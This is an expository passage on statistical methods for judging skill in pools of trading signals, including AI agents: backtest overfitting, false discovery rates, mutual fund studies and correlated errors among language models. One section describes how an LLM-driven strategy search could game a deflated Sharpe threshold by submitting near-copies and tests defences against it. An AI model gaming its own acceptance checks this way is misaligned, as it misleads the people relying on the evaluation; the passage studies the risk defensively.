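For AI agents, the number of columns to use may not be obvious. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. There are 12 candidates if the developer chooses the configuration with the best average, and 60 if the developer keeps the best single run. The paper adds that an agent whose prompt was revised after later feedback cannot be replayed on earlier periods as if the revision had already existed. Published averages alone are also not enough to calculate PBO, because CSCV needs every candidate's returns for the same dates.

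Contributors who joined late cause a similar difficulty, because someone who joined in the third quarter of the worked example would have no score in the split that selects on the first two quarters. Filling the gap with zeros invents a record, and filling it with a backtest mixes simulated and live results. The aggregator can start the table later, which shortens everyone's record, or calculate PBO separately for contributors who joined at about the same time. It should keep the returns of those who quit, up to when they left, because dropping them removes many of the worst performers. To do this, it may have to end one group's table before the first departures and start another afterwards.

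Clones can raise or lower PBO. Many copies of a losing signal fill the bottom of the ranking, so every winner ranks higher and PBO falls. If most of the pool is near-copies of one good signal, the winner will usually be one of them and rank close to the median, so PBO will be high even though the signal works. The aggregator should therefore combine each group of copies into one column before computing PBO.

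### Block length and changing markets

Using more blocks gives more splits, but too many blocks make each one too short to preserve patterns that last for weeks or months. Bailey and colleagues point out that 16 blocks divide four years of daily data into quarters. Six years of data would allow 24 quarterly blocks and 2,704,156 splits, though the amount of information would grow much less than the number of splits.

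An aggregator with three years of monthly returns might divide them into 12 three-month blocks, which give 924 splits. Each half then covers 18 months, over which the annual Sharpe ratio of an unskilled contributor has a standard error of about 0.8, so only large differences in skill would be detectable. Because the aggregator would make its real choice on all three years of data rather than 18 months, PBO will tend to overstate the risk. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues recommend using twice as many observations for the test as for the actual selection.

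Changing markets are a more serious problem. Koshiyama and Firoozye point out that CSCV does not fully preserve time order, since many splits select on later blocks and test on earlier ones. Suppose one contributor was outstanding for the first eight of 16 blocks and useless for the last eight, while everyone else was mediocre throughout. Only two of the 12,870 splits put all the good blocks in one half. In most of the others, each half has three to five good blocks, so the contributor leads in both and PBO is close to zero. Selecting on the first eight blocks and testing on the last eight would expose the failure.

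CSCV also cannot account for changes after the data ends, or detect wrong trading costs or leaked information. Gencay's planted oracle, which had access to the next day's returns, would have passed easily.

### Comparison with other cross-validation schemes

CSCV compares finished records, but contributors also need a way to train and test the models that produce those records. Walk-forward testing trains a model on the past, tests it on the next period and then moves forward. K-fold cross-validation tests on each of k blocks in turn and trains on all the others, including later ones. Purged k-fold removes training examples whose outcomes overlap with the test period. Combinatorial purged cross-validation also removes these examples, but tests on many combinations of blocks.

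*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian et al., 2024) compared these four schemes on simulated markets with price jumps and changing conditions. The combinatorial scheme had the lowest PBO and the best DSR results, while walk-forward testing did particularly badly. Purging made little difference to ordinary k-fold.

These results support using the combinatorial scheme to choose a model's settings. They give less reason to abandon walk-forward tests, because PBO does not account for the benefit of keeping events in order. Nikolopoulos simulated a researcher who picks the best of many strategies on pure noise. The winner's in-sample score rose with the number of strategies, but its walk-forward score stayed at the level expected from luck. A forward test is noisy, but selection does not inflate its score as long as nobody uses the test to choose the winner.

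*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) argues that validation schemes have to trade off enough training data, broad test coverage and strict time order against one another. It also warns that choosing among many configurations favours whichever one best exploits a leak. It recommends choosing the settings with one scheme, possibly purged k-fold, and then confirming the choice on a later period not used in any selection.

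An aggregator can do the same with its pool by running CSCV on older records and saving the latest year for one forward test. It can also check how its acceptance rule treats contributors whose skill it already knows. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) does this for trading research, planting strategies of known quality to test whether a rule works and what is lost by using it. An aggregator could plant simulated records with a true Sharpe ratio of 0 or 1. If a PBO cutoff of 0.05 rejects nearly every pool that contains records with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the cutoff is too strict for that aggregator's data.

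## Estimating how many contributors in a pool are skilled

The probability of backtest overfitting indicates whether an aggregator's ranking carries over to new data, but not how many of its contributors have any skill. An aggregator that wants to keep hundreds of contributors needs to estimate that number and how many of the contributors it picks were only lucky.

The traditional way to handle many tests is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of picking even one unskilled contributor. The Bonferroni correction does this, but with only a few years of data it also rejects most of the skilled contributors. In an equal blend of 300 signals, one useless signal has a weight of only a third of a percent, so it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unskilled contributors among those picked.

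### Ten thousand agents

Suppose a pool has 10,000 AI agents with independent returns. Two percent of them, or 200, have a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, and the other 9,800 have no skill. The aggregator picks every agent whose t-statistic is above 1.64, which happens 5% of the time for an unskilled agent. After one year, the skilled agents' t-statistics average only 1, so about 52 of the 200 pass, along with 490 unskilled agents.

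| Years of data | Significance level | Skilled agents picked | Unskilled agents picked | Unskilled share of picks | Skilled agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52 | 490 | 90% | 148 |
| 4 | 5% | 128 | 490 | 79% | 72 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 28 | 10 | 26% | 172 |
| 4 | 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 2 | 0 | 3% | 198 |

Three more years of data help the skilled agents pass but don't reduce the number of unskilled agents who pass by luck, because 5% of unskilled agents pass however long the record is. To reduce that number, the aggregator has to use a stricter significance level. After four years, moving from the 5% level to the 0.1% level removes 480 unskilled agents and loses 100 skilled ones. The 0.1% level is the better of the two if missing a skilled agent does less than 4.8 times as much harm as picking an unskilled one.

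Leaving skilled agents out of a blend can greatly reduce its performance. If all the agents are equally volatile and the aggregator weights its picks equally, the group chosen at the 5% level has an expected Sharpe ratio of 5.1, compared with 4.5 for the group chosen at the 0.1% level, even though four-fifths of the 5% group have no skill. The unskilled agents add only noise, most of which cancels out. Real pools cannot reach such ratios because their signals overlap, and trading costs would favour a stricter level.

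The unskilled share is an average over all the picks. After four years, an agent that barely passes the 5% threshold has about a 7% chance of being skilled, while one with a t-statistic of 4 has about an 89% chance.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A real aggregator does not know that 2% of its agents are skilled, so it cannot work out the right level in advance. The procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 sets the cutoff from the data:

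1. Calculate a p-value for each of the M contributors and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, q.
3. Compare the kth smallest p-value with the limit q × k / M.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and pick the top k contributors.

Suppose ten contributors have p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.07, 0.075 and 0.15, with the other five above 0.2, and the aggregator accepts a rate of 20%. The first five limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth contributor is the last one within its limit, so the aggregator picks the top four, including the third, whose p-value is above its limit. A Bonferroni correction at 20% would pick only the first.

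If the aggregator picks everyone with a p-value up to c, it should expect at most c × M unskilled contributors among them. Dividing c × M by the number of picks, k, gives an estimate of the unskilled share. The procedure finds the largest group whose estimated share is at most q.

With the 10,000 agents and four years of data, it would give roughly these results:

| Limit on the false discovery rate | Skilled agents picked | Unskilled agents picked |
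|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 | 8 |
| 50% | 61 | 58 |

Researchers often use a limit of 5% or 10%, but either would leave this aggregator with almost no contributors. A limit of 25% or even 50% is reasonable if the aggregator will blend the signals anyway. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent p-values and some forms of positive correlation, but only on average over many pools. If contributors copy one another, the share in any one pool can be far from that average.

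### Storey's estimate of the unskilled share

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the unskilled share of the picks without estimating how much skill the whole pool contains. The statistician John Storey proposed a way to do that in 2002, and Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, applied it to investment funds:

1. Calculate a two-sided p-value for each contributor, which is small if its returns are far from zero in either direction.
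2. Choose a high cutoff λ, such as 0.6, so that almost all p-values above it belong to contributors whose true performance is zero.
3. Count the p-values above λ, and call this number W.
4. Estimate the share of contributors with zero true performance as π₀ = W / [M × (1 − λ)].
5. Estimate the number of lucky picks at any one-sided significance level as that level × π₀ × M.

The fourth step works because the p-values of zero-skill contributors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of them should lie above 0.6. One-sided p-values would not work in a pool with many losing contributors, because their p-values would cluster near 1 and inflate the count above 0.6.

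After four years, about 3,933 of the 10,000 agents would have p-values above 0.6, including 13 skilled agents. Dividing 3,933 by 4,000 gives a π₀ of 98.3%, which implies that 1.7% of the agents have skill, close to the true 2%. The estimated number of lucky picks at the 5% level is 492. Subtracting this from the 618 picks gives an estimate of 126 skilled agents among them, close to the true number of 128.

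These are averages, and estimates from a single pool would be less precise. The standard error of π₀ is about 1.2 percentage points even with 10,000 independent agents, so an estimate of 1.7% skilled is hardly distinguishable from zero. The estimate of 126 skilled picks is more useful because its standard error is about 25.

After only one year, 51 of the skilled agents would also have p-values above 0.6. The method would count them as evidence of more unskilled agents, and its estimate of the skilled share would fall to 0.7%.

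### Skill among mutual funds

Economists have been testing mutual funds for skill since at least 1968, when Michael Jensen examined 115 of them. The usual measure is alpha, the return beyond what a fund would have earned from its exposure to the market and a few well-known investment styles.

Barras and colleagues studied 2,076 US stock funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006. At the 20% two-sided level, 8.2% of the funds had significantly positive alphas after costs, but luck alone would produce such alphas in 7.6% of funds. They estimated that 75.4% of funds had a true alpha of zero, 24.0% had a negative one and only 0.6% had a positive one (standard error 0.8 points).

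A fund with a true alpha of zero after costs still needs enough skill to cover its trading costs and fees. Adding fund expenses back raised the estimated share of funds with positive alphas to 9.6%. Skill also seemed to be disappearing, since the same method had put the skilled share at 14.4% using data available at the end of 1989.

The false discovery rate was nevertheless useful for choosing funds. Each year from 1980, the researchers formed a portfolio of top funds, using a stricter cutoff when they estimated that more of those funds were merely lucky. This portfolio earned a significant alpha of 1.45% a year and did better than always buying the top tenth.

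Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used a method similar to White's reality check on 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns and drew 273 months at random with replacement, using the same months for every fund. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how the funds' t-statistics would be distributed if every true alpha were zero.

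| Percentile of funds' t-statistics | Average if all true alphas were zero | Actual, after expenses | Actual, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, the best funds did about as well as luck would predict, and the rest did worse. Before expenses, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck would predict, which suggests that some managers were good and others bad. The evidence for good managers is moderate, since 8% of the draws produced a 95th percentile at least as high as the actual one. Fama and French found that true alphas with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.25% a year fit the pre-expense results well. About 16% of funds would then have alphas above 1.25%.

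### The dispute over statistical power

Barras and colleagues place three-quarters of funds at exactly zero alpha, while Fama and French's bell curve has hardly any funds there. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) showed that Storey's method could report a large zero-alpha group even if no such group existed. In a simulation where only 1% of funds had zero alpha and the rest followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the method put 70% of the funds at zero.

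This is the same problem as with one year of data on the 10,000 agents. The median fund has only 150 months of returns and the average fund about 180. Over 180 months, the standard error of a typical fund's alpha is about 2% a year, so a fund with a true alpha of 2% has an expected t-statistic of about 1. Many such funds have high p-values, and the method counts them as having zero alpha. In the simulations, it misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% and 90% of those with alphas of plus or minus 1%.

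Barras and colleagues had tested the method in simulations too, but they gave the skilled and unskilled funds alphas of 3.8% and −3.2% and every fund 384 months of data. Adding more funds does not remove the bias, because it does not make each fund's record more informative. Even 200 years of monthly returns were too few when the alphas were 1%. Realistic correlations between funds also made the estimates much less precise, in one case widening the interval for the zero-alpha share by a factor of 4.6.

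Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also found an inconsistency in the original results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alphas after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alphas before expenses. The method finds only about 10%. This argument is hard to rebut because it uses the method's own estimates and does not depend on simulation.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They reproduced the critics' results but reported that reasonable changes to the assumptions made the bias considerably smaller. With data extended to 2018, the method misclassified 32% of funds with an alpha of 2%, instead of 65%. They still recommend the method because it is simple and fast, but advise checking it against the data being used, especially when samples are small.

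The reply is reassuring for anyone with decades of returns, but most aggregators have much shorter records, so the critique matters more for them. With four years of data, Storey's method would misclassify about 16% of agents with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, but 63% of those with a ratio of 0.5. Its estimate of the skilled share is therefore best read as a rough minimum. An aggregator can also fit a bell curve to its pool, as Fama and French did, which allows for many contributors who each have a little skill.

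Extra information can help identify some of the skilled contributors that would otherwise be missed. *Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* combines fund returns with a characteristic of each fund. In simulations, this method detected more of the skilled funds when that characteristic was informative. An aggregator might use the amount of backtesting behind each signal as the characteristic.

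### Measuring missed skill

Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, object that most corrections for repeated testing limit false picks without measuring how much skill they miss. They estimate both errors with a double bootstrap, which resamples the data twice:

1. Assume that some share of the strategies work, such as 10%.
2. Draw months at random from the data, with repeats, and find the 10% of strategies with the highest t-statistics in this sample.
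3. Return to the original data. Set the average returns of those strategies to what they earned in the random sample, and set every other strategy's average to zero.
4. Draw many new samples from the adjusted data, apply the selection rule to each, and count the false picks and misses.
5. Repeat from step 2 and average the results.

They applied this to 484 US stock strategies with returns from 1985 to 2014. If 10% of the strategies worked, a t-statistic cutoff of 2.4 would keep the false discovery rate at 5%. A manager aiming for a ratio of five misses to every false pick would use 2.6. Both cutoffs are below the 3.0 that Harvey, Liu and a co-author had earlier proposed for new discoveries in finance, though they had not meant it as a universal rule.

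At the cutoff of 2.4, however, 18% of the real strategies passed. If only 10% worked, at least 44% of those that passed must have been false, not 5%. Either more than 10% worked or many correlated strategies got lucky at the same time. Harvey and Liu also acknowledge that the database favours strategies already known to have done well. An aggregator using their method should compare the number of contributors that pass with the share it assumed were skilled.

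The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Harvey and Liu divide the number of misses by the number of rejected contributors, which gives 1.7% for the 10,000 agents at the 0.1% level with four years of data. Dividing by the number of skilled agents instead gives 86%. The first figure is low mainly because skill is rare, so an aggregator should look at both.

Harvey and Liu also tested Fama and French's method and found that it often failed to detect skill even when a substantial fraction of funds had it. In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, Chen (2021) similarly argues that researchers who concluded that most published patterns in stock returns were false had treated "insignificant" as if it meant "false".

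### Planting signals to test an admission rule

The October 2026 study *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* planted five signals with real skill among 40 simulated candidates and compared two ways of choosing a candidate. The first always took the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio over 322 days. The second took the best candidate that passed four checks, or no candidate if none passed. To pass, a candidate needed a positive average return in at least three of four sub-periods, a positive average return without its five best days, a large enough sample, and a DSR of at least 0.95.

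The table shows results from a more realistic version, with market returns taken from 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds and 400 runs at each strength.

| Average t-statistic of the planted signals | Wrong picks without the checks | Runs in which any candidate passed the checks | Wrong picks with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |

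The checks prevented most mistakes, but they also rejected many skilled candidates. At a t-statistic of 1.5, always taking the top candidate selected a skilled one in about 325 of the 400 runs, while using the checks did so in 28. At 2.5, the checks still rejected every candidate in most runs, although the top candidate was almost always skilled.

To test whether the checks did more than reduce the number of picks, the study also accepted the top candidate at random, at the same rate as the checks. For the weakest signals in the simpler simulation, it reports that 100% of the random picks were wrong, compared with 40% of the picks that passed the checks. But the top candidate is wrong 59% of the time without any checks, and accepting it at random doesn't change that, so the true error rate of the random picks must also be 59%. The 100% is noise from about seven picks, so the benefit of the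 checks for such weak signals is much less certain than the study suggests.

The study's most useful finding came from a setup mistake. The study first calculated the DSR from total returns, and the DSR rejected every planted signal, even those with a t-statistic of 4, because the market's daily volatility of 2.1% was much larger than the signals' own 0.7%. Once the study subtracted the market return, nearly all the strongest signals passed. Without the planted signals, this error would have looked like a pool with no skill. An aggregator should therefore record how often each of its checks rejects a signal known to be good.

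### Contributors who leave

All these estimates go wrong if the aggregator deletes the accounts of contributors who quit. Suppose 1,000 unskilled contributors join a pool, and those who have lost money after one year leave. About 500 remain. If all 1,000 had stayed, about 50 would have passed a 5% test on two years of returns, and 49 of those are among the contributors who did stay. An aggregator that has deleted the other accounts will expect 25 lucky passes from 500 contributors, see 49, and conclude that about 24 are skilled.

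A small change to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this. The aggregator should include everyone who ever joined when counting M, and assign a p-value of 1 to those who left, since it cannot pick them anyway. It should also fix the evaluation date in advance so that a contributor cannot quit after a lucky year and keep an excellent final record.

Storey's estimate needs more care, because assigning a p-value of 1 to every departed contributor would make the pool look less skilled than it is. The best solution is to keep scoring contributors after they leave, which an aggregator can do if it holds their code, as Quantopian did, or hosts their AI agents. If contributors send only predictions, the aggregator can estimate the skilled share from an early period before many have left, though such a short period will miss much of the skill.

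Mutual-fund data shows how much a missing group can change an average. Fama and French start their sample in 1984 because about 15% of funds in the earlier data reported only annual returns, and these funds earned 5.29% a year less than the others. Leaving them out would have raised the average return by 0.65% a year. Fund companies also tend to open new funds to the public only if their private trial returns were good. Fama and French reduced this bias by including a fund only after it reached $5 million in assets. An aggregator can avoid the same problem by starting every account's record with its first submission, including accounts that a developer says were only for testing.

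Barras and colleagues required 60 months of returns, which excluded funds that closed early. Their main results hardly changed when they reduced the requirement to 36 months, but funds that failed within three years were still missing.

Departures can also make a pool look less skilled. Barras and colleagues note that many fund managers with good records left to run hedge funds, which may be one reason measured skill declined. An aggregator should compare the records of contributors who leave with the records of those who stay, because it may be losing its best contributors to competitors that pay more.

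## Counting independent contributors and detecting copies

Estimates of how much skill a pool holds are most reliable when each contributor brings separate evidence, but their evidence often overlaps. Contributors study the same prices, read the same research on which stocks do well and, if they are AI agents, often run on the same few language models. A thousand submissions may therefore contain only a few dozen distinct ideas.

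This overlap makes contributors pass or fail tests in groups. Suppose 1,000 unskilled contributors submit ten independent signals, each shared by 100 contributors. At the 5% level, 50 contributors still pass on average, but there is a 60% chance that none pass and a 40% chance that at least 100 do. Someone who expected 50 lucky passes and saw 100 would wrongly conclude that about 50 contributors were skilled.

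### Why averaging stops helping

Overlap also limits what an aggregator gains by combining signals. Suppose N signals have returns with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, but the first stays the same, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten signals has 53% of the standard deviation of a single signal. For 100 signals the figure is 46%, and for a million it is 45%.

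The table shows the Sharpe ratio of an equal blend if each signal has a true ratio of 0.5.

| Correlation between signals | 10 signals | 100 signals | 1,000 signals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 5.00 | 15.81 | none |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Even a small correlation matters in a large pool. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, the 618 picked at the 5% level had an expected combined ratio of 5.1. A correlation of just 0.05 between every pair would reduce that ratio to 0.9.

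*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same structure for the errors of language models. Each model's tendency to err on a question is √ρ times a factor common to all the models plus √(1 − ρ) times the model's own noise, and averaging can remove only the noise.

### Three ways to count independent signals

Suppose a pool has six contributors. Four use versions of a momentum strategy, and two use versions of a reversal strategy. The correlation is 0.9 within each group and zero between the groups.

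The Kish size, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the number of independent signals whose average would have the same variance as the average of the actual signals. The variance formula gives

Kish size = N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ̄]

where ρ̄ is the average correlation over all pairs. Seven of the 15 pairs in the example have a correlation of 0.9, so the average is 0.42 and the Kish size is 6/3.1, or 1.9.

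Other measures use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much variation lies along each of N uncorrelated patterns. The eigenvalues always add up to N. If the signals are independent, every eigenvalue is 1, and if they are identical, one eigenvalue is N and the rest are zero. The simplest measure is N divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the momentum group produces an eigenvalue of 3.7 and the reversal group one of 1.9, so this measure gives 6/3.7, or 1.6, and ignores the reversal group's eigenvalue. The effective rank uses all the eigenvalues. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each eigenvalue divided by N, and it equals 2.5 in the example.

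López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, count groups of similar trials instead:

1. Convert each correlation into a distance, √[(1 − ρ)/2], which is 0 for identical signals and 1 for exact opposites.
2. Calculate a second distance by comparing two signals' full lists of distances, so that signals are close if they resemble and differ from the same others.
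3. Sort the signals into k groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Try every k from 2 to N − 1, with several random starts.
4. Give each signal a silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the rest of its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group.
5. Keep the grouping with the highest ratio of the average silhouette score to the scores' standard deviation.
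6. If more than two groups are of below-average quality, regroup their members and keep the new groups if they are better.

In the example, the second distance is 0.32 within a group and 1.39 between groups, so every contributor has a silhouette score of 0.77. Splitting the momentum group into two pairs would reduce its members' scores to zero, so the method finds two groups.

López de Prado and Lewis then combine each group into one portfolio. The number of groups and the variance of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios become the N and V of the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). In simulations with 20 to 160 signals, the method usually found the right number of groups. However, every simulated group had at least two members, because single signals are hard to identify as groups. This is a serious limitation for an aggregator, which especially wants to recognise a contributor whose signal is unlike any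 other.

The method is also slow for large pools because it tries so many groupings. Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, assessed thousands of neural-network settings on ten South African stocks using a version that tried fewer groupings. They reported that the shortcut did not seem to affect their results.

### Choosing the right count

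The Kish size is right for averages but can be badly wrong for judging a winner. For 100 unskilled signals with a correlation of 0.2, it is only 4.8. But shared luck raises or lowers every score together, so the winner depends on the luck that the signals do not share. The best score is expected to be √(1 − ρ) × M(N) standard errors above zero, where ρ is the correlation and M(N) is the expected best score, in standard errors, among N independent unskilled signals. Here that is 0.89 × 2.53 = 2.26, the same as for 48 independent signals.

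The DSR already accounts for this correlation if the aggregator measures V from the trials, because shared luck brings the scores closer together and so lowers V. Replacing N with the Kish size would correct for the same correlation twice.

Tight groups of copies are different, because they hardly change V. If 1,000 submissions are 20 copies each of 50 ideas, the right N is 50, and the five-year threshold should be about 1.02 instead of 1.46. Looser groups fall in between. If 20 unskilled signals in a group have correlations of 0.7, the best of them will still beat the group's average by about one standard error through luck, which is ignored if the group counts as a single trial.

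Short records make any count of independent contributors unreliable. With 36 monthly returns, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.17. A pool of 1,000 unrelated contributors has 499,500 pairs, and the highest correlation among them would be nearly 0.7 by chance. An aggregator can avoid most of this problem by comparing the submitted rankings instead of the returns, since one month's ranking of 500 stocks contains far more information about similarity than one month's return.

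### A threshold inside the search

Aggregators and researchers usually correct for repeated trials after a search is over. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) moves the correction into the search. A language model proposes a trading strategy, the system backtests it, and a critic uses the result to guide the next proposal. After each trial, the system recalculates the DSR's threshold from all trials so far. It accepts a new best strategy only if the strategy's ratio is above the threshold. At the end, it checks the strategy against the final threshold and reports "no certifiable discovery" if nothing passes.

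The study ran 53 searches, each with a budget of 100 candidates, using GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 on US stocks or exchange-traded funds. All 16 searches without the threshold returned a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it returned none. On held-out data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. The one strategy accepted under the threshold had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

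The held-out results are consistent with the rejections but support them only weakly, because intervals of about ±0.9 are too wide to rule out moderate skill. Gençay also added no strategies known to be skilled, so the study does not measure how many good ones the threshold would reject.

The threshold may well reject too many strategies. If 100 trials were independent, unskilled and different only by luck, the best would beat the expected maximum in about 43% of searches, yet only one of the 37 searches produced an accepted strategy. The searches shared data and starting points, so they are not 37 independent tests. Trading costs also push the average unskilled strategy's performance below zero, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

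Overlap between the candidates is another likely reason. In the full-length searches, about 100 trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent return streams by an eigenvalue-based measure, and 10 to 32 by the Kish formula. About two-thirds of GPT-4.1's candidates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier one, compared with just over 40% of Claude's. Using an effective number of trials instead of the full count would have lowered the annual threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

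### How average trials lower the threshold

The threshold is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by M(N). Adding a trial whose Sharpe ratio equals the average leaves the sum of squared deviations unchanged but divides it by a larger number. The standard deviation therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N), while M(N) rises by only about 1/(2N ln N). With 100 trials, the standard deviation falls by about 0.5% and M(N) rises by about 0.1%, so the threshold falls. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

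The effect becomes large when there are many such trials. Suppose the ratios from 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 × 2.07, or 1.04, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.9 fails. After 30 more trials with exactly average ratios, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and M(N) rises to 2.35. The threshold drops to 0.82, so the same strategy passes without any new evidence about it.

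A search program could exploit this by submitting mediocre near-copies, and so could a developer with many accounts in a pool if the aggregator calculates its threshold from all contributors' scores. Gençay tests two defences. The first is a variance floor, fixed in advance at 0.12 from earlier searches, so that the standard deviation is always treated as at least 0.35. In the example, further average trials would then start to raise the threshold again. The second is a threshold that never falls below its highest previous value.

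To test them, Gençay took 12 recorded sequences of trials and inserted 30 near-average ones after the thirtieth.

| Threshold | Median change during the insertions | Sequences with a strategy accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −0.178 | 4 of 12 |
| Variance floor | −0.054 | 1 of 12 |
| Never falls | no fall in any sequence | 1 of 12 |

Even if the threshold never falls, a search can still benefit from submitting filler, because an exploratory trial could permanently raise the threshold and disqualify the current best strategy. Stopping early also helps prevent filler. In every case, stopping once the threshold had been at or above the best ratio for three trials in a row ended the search before the filler insertions began.

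There is little evidence that language models exploit the effect on their own. The median share of near-duplicates was 69% when the critic could see an unprotected threshold, 65% when it saw only ordinary results, and 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure comes from only three searches.

Using an effective number in the live rule would make the problem worse. In the example, suppose the first 30 trials are independent and the 30 added ones are near-copies, correlated with each other at 0.95. The Kish size falls from 30 to about 4, and the threshold drops to about 0.37 instead of 0.82. The full count at least rises with every added trial. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the effective number afterwards, when nobody can influence the decision by adding copies.

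### How often language models err together

Agents that run on different language models can still give correlated signals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

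Accuracy complicates such comparisons because two good models agree on most answers simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

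Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the judgments.

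A panel of models therefore contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives a Kish size of 2.18, and dividing by the largest eigenvalue gives 2.16. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

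Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models in a pool fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but underestimating shared failures matters to an aggregator because no vote among the models can recover an answer that none of them gave.

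A vote may produce the wrong answer even when some model has the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Forecasts resemble trading signals more than quiz answers do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always stayed near 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if their small departures from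 50% were unrelated.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates shared error from random variation in rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around its own average. But the average errors of different models were correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Averaging repeated answers removes the scatter, but most of the shared error remains, even with a wider choice of models.

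These figures show that an aggregator should measure how much submissions overlap instead of assuming that models with different names contribute different ideas. The figures do not directly predict the correlation between trading agents, which may have different data, tools and instructions.

### When copying pays

Contributors may also resemble each other because one copies another. One documented case is Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for AI services. Validators on each subnet score the work of other participants, called miners, and a consensus of these scores determines the miners' pay. The scores are public, so a validator can copy them instead of evaluating any miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes this as free-riding.

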